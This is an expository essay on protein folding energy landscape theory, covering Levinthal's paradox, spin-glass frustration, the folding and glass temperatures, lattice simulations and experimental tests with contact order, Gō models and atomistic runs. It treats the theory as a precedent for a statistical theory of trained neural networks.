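# Protein folding energy landscape theory as a precedent for the statistical theory of trained neural networks

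## What is the protein folding problem, and what kinds of answer can it have?

Protein folding is the process by which a newly made protein, a long, flexible chain, takes on the compact three-dimensional shape in which it functions in a cell. How the chain reaches that shape puzzled chemists and physicists for decades. From 1987 on, physicists answered part of the puzzle with energy landscape theory, which treats a protein statistically, as one member of a large class of disordered systems. The theory explained why folding is possible and why it is fast. It did not predict the shape of any particular protein, which neural networks trained on known structures, above all Google DeepMind's AlphaFold, eventually did. Some researchers now hope to build a statistical theory of trained neural networks, and protein folding is a useful comparison because both statistical theory and the prediction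 of particular structures have a long record there.

A protein is a chain of amino acids, small molecules that come in twenty standard kinds. Chemists call each amino acid in the chain a residue, and the order of the residues is the protein's sequence, which a gene encodes. The chain can rotate about two bonds at every residue, so it can take an enormous number of spatial arrangements. Each arrangement, folded or not, is a conformation. The native structure is the shape the protein folds into under normal conditions. Some amino acids avoid water and others attract it, which explains why a chain in water balls up with its water-avoiding parts inside. But a typical folded protein has only one native structure, and many different conformations would keep those parts inside, as *AI and the problems of protein folding*, an essay on the science blog Soft Machines, points out.

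### Refolding in a test tube

The classic evidence that the sequence fixes the native structure comes from the small enzyme bovine ribonuclease. Chemists already knew that some proteins recover after losing their shape. In his Nobel lecture, *Studies on the Principles that Govern the Folding of Protein Chains*, Anfinsen (1972) credited that observation to earlier workers, going back to Anson and Mirsky in the 1930s. Ribonuclease made it possible to count the alternatives, because its chain of 124 residues carries eight sulfur-containing groups that join in pairs to form four cross-links, called disulfide bonds. Eight groups can pair off in 7 × 5 × 3 × 1 = 105 ways, and the native structure has exactly one of these pairings.

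Anfinsen's group broke all four bonds and unfolded the chain in a strong solution of urea. When they let the bonds form again with the urea still present, they got a mixture of many or all of the 105 pairings. It had about 1% of the enzyme's normal activity, roughly what pairing at random would give. They then removed the urea and added a little mercaptoethanol, a chemical that allows disulfide bonds to break and swap partners. The scrambled mixture turned, often over hours, into a single product that they could not tell apart from native ribonuclease. Nothing else from the cell was there to guide it. (The hours were a worry, since a cell builds the whole chain in about two minutes. The group later found a cellular enzyme that speeds up the swapping, apparently by shuffling the bonds at random until the native set appears.)

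Anfinsen's thermodynamic hypothesis is that, in a protein's normal surroundings, its native structure is the one that gives the whole system, water included, the lowest Gibbs free energy. Free energy is roughly energy minus temperature times entropy, where entropy measures how many arrangements are available to the system. At constant temperature and pressure, a system tends toward its minimum free energy. Since the protein's sequence determines which atoms can interact, it also determines which structure has the lowest free energy in a given environment.

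There are exceptions to the ribonuclease result. Some larger proteins get stuck partway through folding and need helper proteins, called chaperones, to free them. A few proteins switch from one fold to another in response to signals in the cell. *Protein folds vs. protein folding* (Chen, Hassan and colleagues, 2022) discusses both. According to Soft Machines, around 30% of the proteins in human cells have no fixed structure. But many later experiments on small compact proteins agreed with the ribonuclease result, and folding theory mostly deals with these proteins.

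### Levinthal's arithmetic

Even if a minimum of free energy exists, the chain may be unable to reach it in a realistic time. *Funnels, Pathways and the Energy Landscape of Protein Folding* (Bryngelson, Onuchic and colleagues) illustrates the difficulty with a simple calculation. If each of 100 residues has only two possible conformations, the chain has 2¹⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰. At one picosecond (10⁻¹² seconds) each, searching through all of them would take about 10¹⁸ seconds, which is more than ten billion years. Yet real proteins of about this size can fold in seconds or less.

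The argument goes back to the molecular biologist Cyrus Levinthal, though his numbers were different. In *How to Fold Graciously* (1969), a talk written up by another participant, Levinthal estimated that a chain of 150 residues has 10³⁰⁰ possible conformations. Since proteins fold in a few seconds, he reckoned that a chain could try at most about 10⁸ of them while folding. Anfinsen made a separate estimate for a protein of 149 residues. He assumed that each residue has two rotatable bonds and that each bond has two or three favoured positions, which gives between 4¹⁴⁹ and 9¹⁴⁹ conformations, or roughly 10⁹⁰ to 10¹⁴². These estimates differ enormously, but even 10³⁰ conformations would be far too many for a chain to try.

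People now call this Levinthal's paradox, but Levinthal himself took it as evidence that something guides the chain, not as a contradiction. He concluded that short stretches of sequence quickly form stable local contacts, which determine how the rest folds. Anfinsen also thought that so fast a process must run along a limited number of pathways. The two men disagreed about the end point. A chain that follows a guided route might stop in the first deep energy well it reaches, and Levinthal saw no reason why that well had to be the lowest.

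Levinthal's evidence came from mutant versions of an enzyme called alkaline phosphatase. Once unfolded, certain mutants recovered only below 37°C, yet once formed, they stayed intact up to 90°C. If the native structure were whatever is most stable at a given temperature, a protein that survives at 90°C ought to be able to form at 40°C. This is decent evidence that the route matters, but weaker evidence about how a single chain folds, because Levinthal himself reported that the slow step was the joining of two chains into the pair that makes up the working enzyme.

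The calculation depends on the implicit assumption that all conformations are equally likely on the way from the unfolded state to the folded one. Bryngelson and colleagues identify this as its weak point, and remark that by the same reasoning crystals could never form. A chain is more likely to be in a conformation of lower free energy. An example with 100 two-way switches shows how much this can matter. If a single light comes on only when all 100 switches are right, finding the combination may take 2¹⁰⁰ attempts, but if each switch has its own light, 100 flips are enough. A protein chain is not that simple, because its residues affect one another. Still, if free energy falls on average as the chain comes to resemble its native structure, the search is very different from a blind one. Energy landscape theory went on to develop this picture, called a funnel, as its answer.

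That answer raises another question, namely why the free energy of a protein should slope so conveniently in the first place.

### Three questions with one name

"The protein folding problem" can mean any of the following:

1. **Prediction:** which structure does a given sequence take?
2. **Mechanism:** how does the chain reach that structure, and how fast?
3. **Foldability:** why does any sequence fold reliably at all?

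*Structural Biology in the AlphaFold Era* (Balasco, Esposito and Vitagliano, 2025) divides the subject slightly differently, using a well-known scheme by the biophysicist Ken Dill and coworkers. That scheme also includes prediction and mechanism, but it has the "physical folding code" instead of foldability. The code is the balance of forces between atoms that favours the native structure. Someone who knew it exactly and had unlimited computing power could predict structures from it, but a program might output correct structures without containing the code in any form that a chemist could extract and use.

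Foldability is the least obvious of the three questions, since every protein that a biology student meets seems to fold. Levinthal considered whether a random sequence of 150 amino acids would need to have a unique fold, and answered "Probably not." Later experiments support him. Bryngelson and colleagues cite work on random and designed sequences in which most chains had several folded structures and few folded reliably. They also point out that finding the lowest free energy state of an arbitrary chain is an NP-complete problem, a kind for which nobody knows an efficient general method and most experts believe that none exists. This result concerns the worst case, so it does not show that any actual protein is hard to fold, but it does suggest that for some sequences neither a computer nor nature can reach the minimum in reasonable time. Either natural proteins fold to a state other than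 the minimum, then, or evolution has selected sequences that can reach it, and the NP-completeness result alone does not show which.

Answering one question can do almost nothing to answer the others. Chen and colleagues compare knowing only the final structure to seeing only the last scene of a film and learning how it ends but not why. Conversely, a physicist could explain why small proteins as a class fold quickly, and why most random chains do not, without knowing what ribonuclease looks like.

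### Averages and particular cases

The same gap between the class and the individual case exists outside protein folding. *Science and Complexity* (1948), which the mathematician Warren Weaver wrote long before anyone had a theory of folding, illustrates it with billiards. With nineteenth-century mechanics, one can calculate the motion of one ball on a table, or with more effort two or three, but ten or fifteen are too many in practice. With millions of balls on a huge table, the problem becomes easier again if one asks different questions, such as how many balls hit a given stretch of the rail per second, or how far a ball travels on average between collisions. These can be answered statistically with useful precision, even though no single ball can be traced. A life insurance company likewise relies on the overall death rate without knowing who will die.

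Weaver called such cases problems of disorganized complexity. The method works only if the balls move in a helter-skelter way. If they all move along parallel paths, they never collide, and the usual averages are useless. He used "organized complexity" for problems in which many factors fit together in a particular arrangement. For these, he wrote, "something more is needed than the mathematics of averages". In one of his examples, from chemistry, two substances consist of the same atoms in mirror-image patterns, but one is a poison and the other is harmless. He thought science should learn to handle such problems within fifty years, and he placed much of his hope in the new electronic computers.

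Proteins can be studied statistically, but some of their properties depend on the exact sequence of amino acids. Bryngelson and colleagues argue that a protein has so many possible conformations that a statistical treatment is both possible and necessary. Many very different sequences also fold to essentially the same structure, so there is a population of sequences to average over. But if the 124 amino acids of ribonuclease were joined in a different order, the result would almost certainly not be ribonuclease, even though its composition would be identical. Predicting a particular protein's structure therefore requires knowing the order. Averages are more likely to help explain foldability and the general features of the folding mechanism.

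The economist Friedrich Hayek took up the distinction and asked what a theory of organized complexity can still predict, first in a 1964 essay, *The Theory of Complex Phenomena*, and again in his 1974 Nobel lecture, *The Pretence of Knowledge*. In the lecture, he argued that the outcome in such a structure depends on how the individual elements connect with each other as well as on what they are and how often they occur, so statistics about the elements cannot replace information about each one. Without that information, a theory can make only what he called pattern predictions, which concern the general features of the result. Someone who knows the rules of a ball game can predict what kinds of moves the players will make, but not who will win. Likewise, an economist can state the conditions under which supply will match demand without being able to calculate the prices at which it happens.

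Hayek insisted that pattern predictions are still science because they can turn out false. For proteins, one such prediction is that most random sequences will lack a single stable fold. It doesn't specify any particular structure, but experiments could have refuted it.

Hayek's account of why individual predictions fail fits proteins less well. He thought the obstacle was nearly always missing data. Nobody can collect all the facts known to every buyer and seller, but if somebody could, modern computers should have little trouble putting them into the equations and deriving a prediction. With proteins, the key particulars were available early. By the 1960s chemists had the complete sequence of ribonuclease and knew in broad terms what surrounded the molecule, yet prediction from sequence stayed out of reach for decades. *Lesser Degrees of Explanation*, a paper on Hayek's methodology, distinguishes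 missing data from a "theory problem", in which a model is so underspecified that even all the data would not yield a full explanation. Protein structure prediction suffered much more from the theory problem than from missing data. That leaves more room for progress than Hayek's pessimism about markets would suggest, because a better model can cure a theory problem.

We can ask the same two kinds of question about trained neural networks. A neural network is a large formula with many adjustable numbers called weights. Today's large language models have billions of them or more. An input such as a sentence is turned into numbers and passed through a series of layers. In the simplest design, each unit in a layer takes a weighted sum of the numbers from the layer before and applies a simple function to it, for instance replacing negative values with zero. The resulting numbers are the network's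 activations, which change with every input, while the weights of a finished network stay fixed. Training usually starts from random weights. The loss, L, measures the error in the network's outputs on a batch of examples, and gradient descent then moves every weight w a small step in the direction that reduces the loss: w ← w − η ∂L/∂w, where η sets the size of the step. After many repetitions the network performs its task, although no programmer chose the final weights. One kind of question is why this works in general, that is, why such a simple procedure reaches a low loss and why the network then copes with examples that were not in its training data. The other is what a particular network has learned, meaning which features of the input its activations represent and what computation leads to a given answer. Lack of data is even less of an obstacle here than it was with proteins, since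 anyone who has the network's file can read every weight exactly.

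## How does energy landscape theory explain that proteins fold?

An energy landscape is the free energy of a protein chain, averaged over the surrounding water, as a function of the chain's conformation. Levinthal's blind search corresponds to a landscape like a golf course, flat everywhere except for one hole. A chain of amino acids does not necessarily have a landscape that slopes toward its native structure. Physicists used ideas from the study of an unusual class of magnets to work out what landscape a chain should have by default, and how far a protein's landscape has to depart from that default for it to fold.

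### Spin glasses and frustration

A spin glass is an alloy with magnetic atoms scattered through it at random, each acting as a tiny magnet, or spin. Some pairs of spins have lower energy when they point the same way, and others when they point opposite ways. Suppose three spins all interact, and every pair has lower energy when its members point opposite ways. If the first two do, the third has to match one of them, so at least one pair is left with higher energy. Physicists call this conflict frustration. Frustration is widespread in a large sample, so the alloy has a great many completely different arrangements of spins with almost the same low energy and high energy barriers between them. As the alloy cools, it gets stuck in one of these arrangements, much as a liquid that cools too fast to crystallize becomes a glass.

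A random chain of amino acids has the same problem because its residues are tied together. When two water-avoiding residues from distant parts of the chain come into contact, their neighbours are brought together too, and in a random sequence many of those neighbours will be badly matched. A stretch of chain may also tend to coil into a helix even though its available contacts favour a different local shape. Bryngelson and colleagues therefore expect a typical random chain to have a rough landscape, with many deep valleys corresponding to entirely different folds.

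### The two postulates

Bryngelson and Wolynes (1987) first applied spin glass theory to protein folding in *Spin glasses and the statistical mechanics of protein folding*. Their model gives each residue one native state and about ten others. The energy of a conformation is a sum of terms for single residues, for neighbours along the chain, and for residues that are far apart in the sequence but touch in space. That sum was hard to analyze directly, so they replaced it with random numbers that have similar statistics. They compared this step to Eugene Wigner's use of random matrices to describe heavy atomic nuclei.

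Energy landscape theory explains folding with two postulates. The first is that contacts absent from the native structure have random energies, so a misfolded protein behaves like a random chain. The second is that native contacts are, on average, more stabilizing than expected by chance. In the simplest version of the model, every native contact has the same energy, which is lower than the average for non-native contacts.

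Bryngelson and Wolynes called the second postulate the principle of minimal frustration. It amounts to the claim that natural selection has favoured sequences whose interactions conflict relatively little in the native structure. As evidence, they pointed to known folded proteins, whose helices and sheets fit well with how the whole chain packs. If the two often conflicted, methods that predict helices and sheets from the sequence would fail badly, and they don't. The biophysicist Nobuhiro Gō had already built a similar consistency into his folding models.

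The principle allows some frustration to remain. There is no obvious selective pressure to remove more than a protein must lose to fold and stay folded, and other demands on the sequence may limit how much can be removed.

### Random energies and the glass temperature

The first postulate makes the misfolded states easy to treat mathematically. In the random energy model, which Bernard Derrida devised for spin glasses, each state's energy is drawn independently from the same Gaussian distribution. The derivation below follows two reviews, *Theory of Protein Folding* (Onuchic, Luthey-Schulten and Wolynes, 1997) and *Learning To Fold Proteins Using Energy Landscape Theory* (Schafer, Kim and colleagues, 2018).

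Let a chain have Ω₀ compact, misfolded conformations. Their entropy is S₀ = k_B ln Ω₀, where k_B is Boltzmann's constant. Let their energies have mean Ē and standard deviation ΔE, which measures how rough the landscape is. The number of conformations near energy E is Ω₀ times the Gaussian, and its logarithm gives the entropy at that energy (leaving out a small term):

S(E) = S₀ − k_B (E − Ē)² / (2ΔE²)

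(The version in Schafer and colleagues has a stray minus sign, which would make the entropy rise away from the average.)

At temperature T, the chance of finding the chain in one particular conformation is proportional to exp(−E/k_BT). Each low-energy conformation is therefore more likely than each high-energy one, but there are fewer of them. The product of the two factors peaks at the most probable energy:

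E_mp = Ē − ΔE² / (k_BT)

Putting this energy into the entropy formula gives the entropy of the conformations that the chain actually occupies:

S(E_mp) = S₀ − ΔE² / (2k_BT²)

As the temperature falls, this entropy shrinks, and at some point it reaches zero. The chain has then run out of alternatives and sits in one of a few lowest-energy conformations. This is the entropy crisis, and it defines the glass temperature:

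T_g = √(ΔE² / (2k_B S₀))

At T_g, the most probable energy has fallen to Ē − ΔE √(2S₀/k_B), the energy of the best random trap, which is the lowest-energy misfolded conformation likely to arise by chance. Below T_g, identical chains in a solution are each stuck in a single conformation, which differs from molecule to molecule.

The least realistic step is the assumption that energies are independent, because two conformations that share most of their contacts must have similar energies. Bryngelson and Wolynes defended the assumption by arguing that a change in one residue's state can bring very different parts of the chain into contact. According to Schafer and colleagues, later calculations that included correlations between conformations still gave characteristic temperatures close to the simple ones. However, a more refined theory, in Takada and Wolynes's *Statics, metastable states and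 barriers in protein folding*, found that a chain freezes in two stages. Enormous numbers of long-lived traps appear first, and a few of the deepest dominate only at a lower temperature, which corresponds to T_g here. The chain's motion therefore starts to slow somewhat above T_g.

### The folding temperature

Whether the chain folds depends on how the native structure competes with all of these misfolded conformations together. Their free energy is E_mp − T S(E_mp), or

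F = Ē − ΔE² / (2k_BT) − T S₀

The theory treats the native structure as a single conformation with energy E_N and no entropy, so its free energy is E_N. This is a simplification because a folded protein still moves. *Frustration In Physiology And Molecular Medicine* gives the example of hemoglobin, which oxygen could not enter if the protein were completely rigid.

Let δE = Ē − E_N be the energy gap between the average misfolded conformation and the native one. The folding temperature T_f is where the two free energies are equal, which requires

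δE = T_f S₀ + ΔE² / (2k_B T_f)

From the formula for T_g, ΔE² equals 2k_B S₀ T_g². Substituting this and writing r for the ratio T_f/T_g gives

δE = S₀ T_g (r + 1/r)

The best random trap lies below the average by ΔE √(2S₀/k_B), which is the same as 2S₀T_g. Dividing the gap by this depth leaves a very simple result:

gap / depth of the best trap = (r + 1/r) / 2

When r is 1, the native structure is as deep as the deepest random trap. As r rises above 1, the native structure becomes deeper, at first only slightly.

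The backbone of a free 60-residue protein chain has perhaps three to five conformations per residue, but only about 1.5 if the chain must be compact and cannot overlap itself. With k_B = 1, S₀ is then 60 × ln 1.5, or about 24.3, which corresponds to about 37 billion compact conformations. In energy units where T_g = 1, ΔE is about 7.0 and the best random trap lies 48.7 below the average. If r is 1.6, a common estimate for real proteins, the native structure lies 54.1 below the average, which is only about 11% deeper than the trap.

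Such a small margin is enough because the native structure competes mainly with the large number of other conformations, rather than with any single trap. At T_f, the chain in this example spends half its time in the native structure and the other half spread over roughly 2.7 million misfolded conformations. The native structure is then about 30 times as likely as the best single trap.

A random sequence would seldom have even this margin by chance. In the same model, the probability that a random 60-residue chain has any conformation this low in energy is around one in six thousand, and it falls exponentially as chains get longer. The theory therefore attributes the margin to evolution. It does not derive minimal frustration from more basic principles, and Bryngelson and colleagues acknowledge that the energy gap follows almost by definition from the assumption that native contacts are especially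 stable. But the theory does estimate how much extra stability selection had to provide.

### Why a high ratio means fast folding

The native structure is stable only below T_f, and the chain can rearrange at a reasonable speed only above T_g. A protein needs a range of temperatures where both are true, so T_f must exceed T_g. The higher the ratio T_f/T_g, the wider this range and the faster the chain rearranges at temperatures where folding is favourable.

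The effect on speed is large. Most conformations around a trap have roughly the average energy Ē. To leave a typical occupied conformation, the chain therefore has to climb about ΔE²/k_BT, which takes a time of

t = t₀ exp[(ΔE/k_BT)²]

where t₀ is the time for one sizeable movement of the chain. Bryngelson and colleagues give this formula for temperatures of at least twice T_g. Nearer to T_g the chain increasingly escapes by finding a rare low barrier, and at T_g itself the time reaches t₀ exp(S₀/k_B), which is the time to go through all the compact conformations one after another. Levinthal's search thus returns at T_g, though only among compact conformations. In the 60-residue example, escape takes about 37 billion movements at T_g but only about 190,000 at twice T_g. At 1.6 times T_g it falls in between.

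Folding requires an energy slope toward the native structure, because easy escape from traps would not be enough if that structure were an isolated hole in the landscape. The second postulate also accounts for this slope. The energy of a conformation is a sum over its contacts, so a conformation with half of the native contacts has, on average, about half of the extra stability, and the energy gap builds up gradually as native contacts form. The ratio T_f/T_g measures how steep the slope is compared with the bumps on it. Schafer and colleagues state that the folding time grows only as a power of the chain length for sequences with a high enough ratio, whereas it grows exponentially for random chains.

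For large gaps, Onuchic and colleagues give a convenient shortcut:

T_f/T_g ≈ (δE/ΔE) √(2k_B/S₀)

This approximation shows that the ratio does not depend on chain length, because δE, ΔE² and S₀ all grow in proportion to length. But it is too crude for ratios near 1.6, and would give 2.2 in the example above.

### Where the figure of 1.6 comes from

Onuchic and coworkers estimated the ratio of 1.6 for a 60-residue helical protein from other measurements; no one has measured it directly. *Navigating the Folding Routes* (Wolynes, Onuchic and Thirumalai, 1995) summarizes their analysis. They used a theory of helix formation to calculate the conformational entropy from the measured helix content of collapsed but unfolded chains. They then used thermodynamics at the folding temperature to find the slope of the landscape. Measurements of how fast collapsed, unfolded chains move gave the roughness,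 which they combined with the entropy to calculate T_g. The resulting ratio matched the one in a computer model of a chain on a lattice with three kinds of bead.

The estimate therefore relies on the theory it is meant to inform and on rather indirect data. Helix formation removes much of the chain's freedom, and the entropy in that analysis was therefore only a little larger than that of a model chain of 27 beads. So the 24.3 in the example above is probably too high for a real helical protein, but the 11% margin is unaffected because S₀ cancels out of the formula.

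Onuchic and colleagues discuss another estimate, based on heat measurements of the seed protein legumin in bulk. The native material unfolded at about 410 K, and the unfolded material turned glassy at about 320 K, which gives a ratio of 1.3. They consider this an underestimate for single molecules in water, because the bulk material should become glassy at a higher temperature than an isolated chain. At a ratio of 1.3, the native structure would be only about 3.5% deeper in energy than the best trap. Both estimates put the ratio above 1, but not by much.

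### A chain of 27 beads

Computer simulations show how frustration affects an individual chain. Bryngelson and colleagues analyse simulations by Socci and Onuchic of a chain of 27 beads on a cubic lattice. The beads come in two types, A and B. Two beads that are adjacent on the lattice but not along the chain form a contact, which has an energy of −3 if they are the same type and −1 if they differ. The most compact conformations are 3 × 3 × 3 cubes, which have 28 contacts.

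One sequence has a lowest-energy conformation, or ground state, in which all 28 contacts are strong, for a total energy of −84, so the sequence has no frustration. Most of its conformations with energies just above the ground state share between 18 and 26 contacts with the ground state. One with energy −78, for example, shares 26, so a chain in this conformation is nearly folded.

The ground state of a frustrated sequence has 24 strong contacts and 4 weak ones, for a total energy of −76. Some conformations with slightly higher energy share only 4 to 12 contacts with the ground state. One of these has an energy of −72, only 4 units higher, and shares 9 contacts. A chain caught in this trap has to take most of its structure apart to reach the ground state.

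The simulations covered six sequences:

| Sequence | Ground state energy | T_f | T_g | T_f/T_g | Fastest folding time (million steps) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, unfrustrated | −84 | 1.29 | 1.00 | 1.29 | 20 |
| 2, unfrustrated (sequence 3 with one bead changed) | −84 | 1.26 | 0.96 | 1.31 | 16 |
| 3, random | −82 | 1.15 | 0.98 | 1.17 | 23 |
| 4, random | −80 | 0.95 | 1.07 | 0.89 | 52 |
| 5, random | −80 | 0.93 | 1.09 | 0.85 | 93 |
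| 6, random | −76 | 0.83 | 1.01 | 0.82 | 97 |

The folding time here is the number of steps until the chain first reaches its ground state, at whichever temperature is best for that sequence. Even the worst sequence gets there in about six times as many steps as the best one. Its real problem is that T_f is below T_g. At temperatures where the chain moves freely, it reaches the ground state and soon leaves again, and at temperatures where the ground state would be stable, the chain barely moves. (T_g in the table is a practical definition, based on when folding becomes too slow for the simulation. Making the time limit eight times longer or shorter changed it by only about 10%.)

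The random energy model agrees well with these simulations. Contacts have an average energy of −2, and each differs from that by 1 in either direction, so 28 contacts have a mean energy of −56 and a ΔE² of about 28. At 1.5 conformations per bead, S₀ is 10.9. The formulas then give a T_g of about 1.1 and an energy of about −81 for the deepest random trap. In the simulations, the glass temperatures are all near 1, and the ground states of the four random sequences range from −76 to −82.

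The formula is less accurate for the folding temperature, T_f. For a ground state at −84 it gives about 1.9, against roughly 1.3 in the simulations, probably because it counts only the cubes, while the ground state also competes with many looser conformations. Bryngelson and colleagues estimate that about a billion conformations have 25 contacts, and using those in place of the cubes lowers the result to about 1.1. The simple theory is good for rough magnitudes, but its value for T_f depends a lot on which conformations are counted.

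### What the funnel diagram shows and hides

The energy landscape is usually drawn as a funnel. Its vertical axis is energy, and its width at each height represents entropy, or the number of conformations available at that energy. The wide rim represents the unfolded chain, the narrow bottom represents the native structure, and bumps on the sides represent traps. Many routes lead down from the rim, so different molecules of one protein can fold in different ways and still reach the same structure.

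Wolynes and colleagues used the corresponding lattice model to label the folding funnel of a fast-folding helical protein with 60 residues. Near the top of the funnel, the chain has collapsed and formed about a quarter of its native contacts. The bottleneck comes when about three fifths have formed. Distinct, partly misfolded intermediates appear only at about three quarters.

The bottleneck is hard to see in the drawing. A ball rolling down a funnel would meet no barrier, because the energy falls all the way. A chain also loses entropy as it descends, and what counts is the free energy, which combines the two. Let Q be the fraction of native contacts that the chain has formed. The formula for F then applies separately at every value of Q:

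F(Q) = Ē(Q) − ΔE²(Q) / (2k_BT) − T S₀(Q)

As Q rises, the first term falls and favours folding, while the last term rises and opposes it. The two nearly cancel, but around Q = 0.6 the loss of entropy outweighs the fall in energy, which leaves a modest barrier of about 3 k_BT. Because of this barrier, energy can slope smoothly while folding is still all-or-none, as it is for many small proteins, which are nearly always found either folded or unfolded.

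Drawings of landscapes also reduce a space of hundreds of dimensions to two, as *Solution of Levinthal's Paradox and a Physical Theory of Protein Folding Times* notes. *Visualization of Protein Folding Funnels in Lattice Models* constructs funnels from simulated data by placing similar conformations close together. Only the relative distances between points in those pictures carry information, so the directions have no particular meaning.

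Because a chain cannot pass through itself, two conformations may look alike and have similar energies but be connected only by a long detour. Bryngelson and colleagues describe simulations of two model sequences by Leopold, Montal and Onuchic. One quickly reached its lowest-energy structure, which had many connections to other low-energy structures. The other failed to reach its lowest-energy structure in several long runs, and that structure had few such connections. A funnel drawn from energies alone would not show this difference in connections.

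### Common and individual behaviour

The theory's averages apply to a particular protein only for self-averaging properties, meaning those for which nearly every member of a class has a value close to the class average. Bryngelson and colleagues use brass as an example. The copper and zinc atoms are arranged differently in every piece, yet all pieces with the same composition have nearly the same density and hardness. Among sequences with the same length and composition as the enzyme lysozyme, the size of the collapsed chain is probably self-averaging, but the enzyme's function almost certainly is not.

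The 27-bead simulations show the same division. All six sequences have a T_g between 0.96 and 1.09 and collapse in about the same time at moderate to high temperatures, but their T_f ranges from 0.83 to 1.29 and their folding times differ widely. This is because, as Takada and Wolynes explain, the energy of the native structure depends strongly on the specific sequence, whereas the energies of structures unrelated to it average out. T_g depends only on the misfolded conformations, while T_f also depends on δE, which the theory takes as given because its formulas don't include the sequence.

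Temperature affects how much a protein's folding depends on the details of its sequence. Well above T_g, a chain can take many routes through the bottleneck. The overall rate is an average over these routes, so a single mutation should usually change it by at most a small factor. Below T_g, only a few routes remain open. Molecules stuck in different traps then fold at different rates, and an intermediate that is prominent in one protein may be missing from a mutant that differs by one residue.

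According to energy landscape theory, a protein can fold quickly without following a single pathway. Biochemists had looked for each protein's folding pathway for decades, partly because Levinthal's argument seemed to require one. Bryngelson and colleagues note the irony that the proteins with the most clearly defined pathways would be those that can hardly fold at all.

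## Which predictions of the theory have held up, and which are disputed?

If natural proteins have as little frustration as energy landscape theory claims, misfolded traps should have little effect on how they fold. The shape of the native structure should largely determine how fast a protein folds and which parts form first, and the finer details of its sequence should matter less. Most results from simulations and from experiments on small proteins agree with the theory, although some of the tests were much easier to pass than others.

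### Contact order

A protein's contact order is the average separation, along the chain, of residues that touch in the native structure. Researchers usually divide it by the length of the chain, L:

contact order = (1 / LN) Σ |i − j|

The sum runs over all N contacts, and i and j are the positions of the two touching residues. In a helix, residues mostly touch others three or four places away along the chain, so helical proteins tend to have a low contact order. A sheet can bring together strands from opposite ends of the chain, which raises the contact order.

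In 1998, Plaxco, Simons and Baker reported that small proteins with a low contact order tend to fold faster. One likely reason is that a chain loses more entropy when it closes a long loop than when it closes a short one. If each protein's folding speed depended mainly on its own particular traps, this correlation between native shape and speed should be weak or absent.

The correlation between contact order and folding rate was observed in the data, and the theory had not predicted it. Proteins with different contact orders also differ in other ways that affect speed, such as stability. Faísca, Travasso and colleagues (2012), in *Why Do Protein Folding Rates Correlate with Metrics of Native Topology?*, avoided this problem by simulating circular permutants. A circular permutant is a chain whose two ends have been joined and which has been cut open somewhere else, so it can keep the same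 native shape while its contact order changes. They traced the correlation to the transition state, the partly folded conformations at the top of the free energy barrier. When the native structure has a high contact order, the transition state does too, so the chain must bring distant residues together before crossing the barrier. But their model favoured native contacts from the start, so it could not show that traps are unimportant.

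### Gō models and mutations

A simulation in which only native contacts lower the energy is called a Gō model, after Nobuhiro Gō. In the simplest version, every native contact lowers it by the same amount, and all other pairs of residues only repel each other when they get too close. The sequence affects the model only by determining the native structure.

Experimenters can check such a model against phi-values, which show how much of the native structure has formed around a given residue at the transition state. They mutate the residue, then measure how much the mutation raises the folding barrier (ΔΔG‡) and how much it destabilizes the native structure (ΔΔG):

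Φ = ΔΔG‡ / ΔΔG

If a mutation destabilizes the native structure by 2 kcal/mol and raises the barrier by 1.8 kcal/mol, Φ is 0.9, and the residue's contacts have mostly formed by the transition state. If the barrier rises by only 0.2 kcal/mol, Φ is 0.1, and the contacts have hardly formed.

In *The Dominant Folding Route Minimizes Backbone Distortion in SH3*, Lammert, Noel and Onuchic (2012) applied a Gō model to SH3, a small protein domain made of five strands. They represented each of its 57 residues by one bead and gave all 140 native contacts equal strength. At the transition state, the three central strands had mostly formed a sheet while the two end strands were still loose, in qualitative agreement with the mutation data. Experiments also show that SH3 domains with dissimilar sequences fold by the same mechanism, as expected if the folded structure determines the route.

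Loop entropy alone does not explain this route, because one hairpin in SH3 forms late even though its contacts are about as local as those in the central sheet. Lammert and colleagues found that chains folding in the wrong order had slightly distorted backbones. Extra deviations of less than 0.2 ångströms per contact, over 70 contacts, were enough to account for the difference in contact energy. Because such small effects matter, adding side chains to a model can switch its dominant route.

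A Gō model takes a protein's native structure as input. Its success therefore shows that the native structure influences the folding pathway, but the model cannot predict that structure.

One known exception is Im7, an 87-residue bacterial protein that neutralizes the toxin colicin E7. It folds through an intermediate stabilized by non-native contacts, which a pure Gō model cannot reproduce. *Frustration In Physiology And Molecular Medicine* attributes the intermediate to highly frustrated residues on the protein's surface, and Lammert and colleagues report that other researchers have linked the frustrated regions in Im7 to its function of binding a partner. The proposed explanation is that evolution kept some residues that hinder folding because the protein needs them to function. This is reasonable, but it was proposed after the exception was known.

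### Non-native contacts in atomistic simulations

Testing whether non-native contacts matter requires a simulation that lets them form and stabilize the chain. Best, Hummer and Eaton (2013), in *Native contacts determine protein folding mechanisms in atomistic simulations*, analysed long simulations by D. E. Shaw Research, a group that built a specialized computer for this work. The simulations included every atom of the protein and the surrounding water, and the rules for forces between atoms were not tailored to any one protein. Best and colleagues studied nine proteins of roughly 20 to 80 residues, with folding times from microseconds to milliseconds.

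They first asked whether Q, the fraction of native contacts formed, is enough to locate the transition state. They measured how likely a chain with a given Q is to be on a transition path, a stretch of the simulation that crosses directly between the unfolded and folded states. For a randomly jostled chain, this probability can be at most 0.5. At the top of the barrier, a chain is equally likely to have come from either side and to leave on either side, so half of all visits belong to complete crossings. If Q were a poor measure of progress, chains at the top of the barrier would have the same Q as many chains that were not crossing, and the peak probability would be much lower. For a variant of a bacterial protein called protein G, the peak was about 0.45, close to the 0.46 in a Gō model of protein G. The other eight proteins also had sharp peaks near 0.5.

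A good result for Q does not rule out a role for particular non-native contacts. Best and colleagues therefore compared how long each contact lasts on transition paths and in the unfolded state. Native contacts tended to last longer on transition paths. For non-native contacts, the logarithm of the ratio of the two durations was centred on zero, and most of its spread matched what chance alone would produce. A few non-native contacts lasted longer on transition paths, but nearly all of them were close to native ones. Similar contacts close to native ones also lasted longer in the Gō model, where non-native contacts have no attraction, so geometry is enough to explain them. Best and colleagues also measured how strongly the presence of each contact indicates that a chain is on a transition path, and reached the same conclusion.

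The clear exception was α3D, a designed protein. Its helices often packed together in a shifted position before reaching the native structure, probably because each contains a repeating pattern of residues. Best and colleagues point out that the designers selected α3D for a stable structure, whereas evolution also selects against competing structures. A natural protein, λ-repressor, showed a similar but apparently weaker tendency, so the difference between designed and natural proteins may not fully explain the shifted packing.

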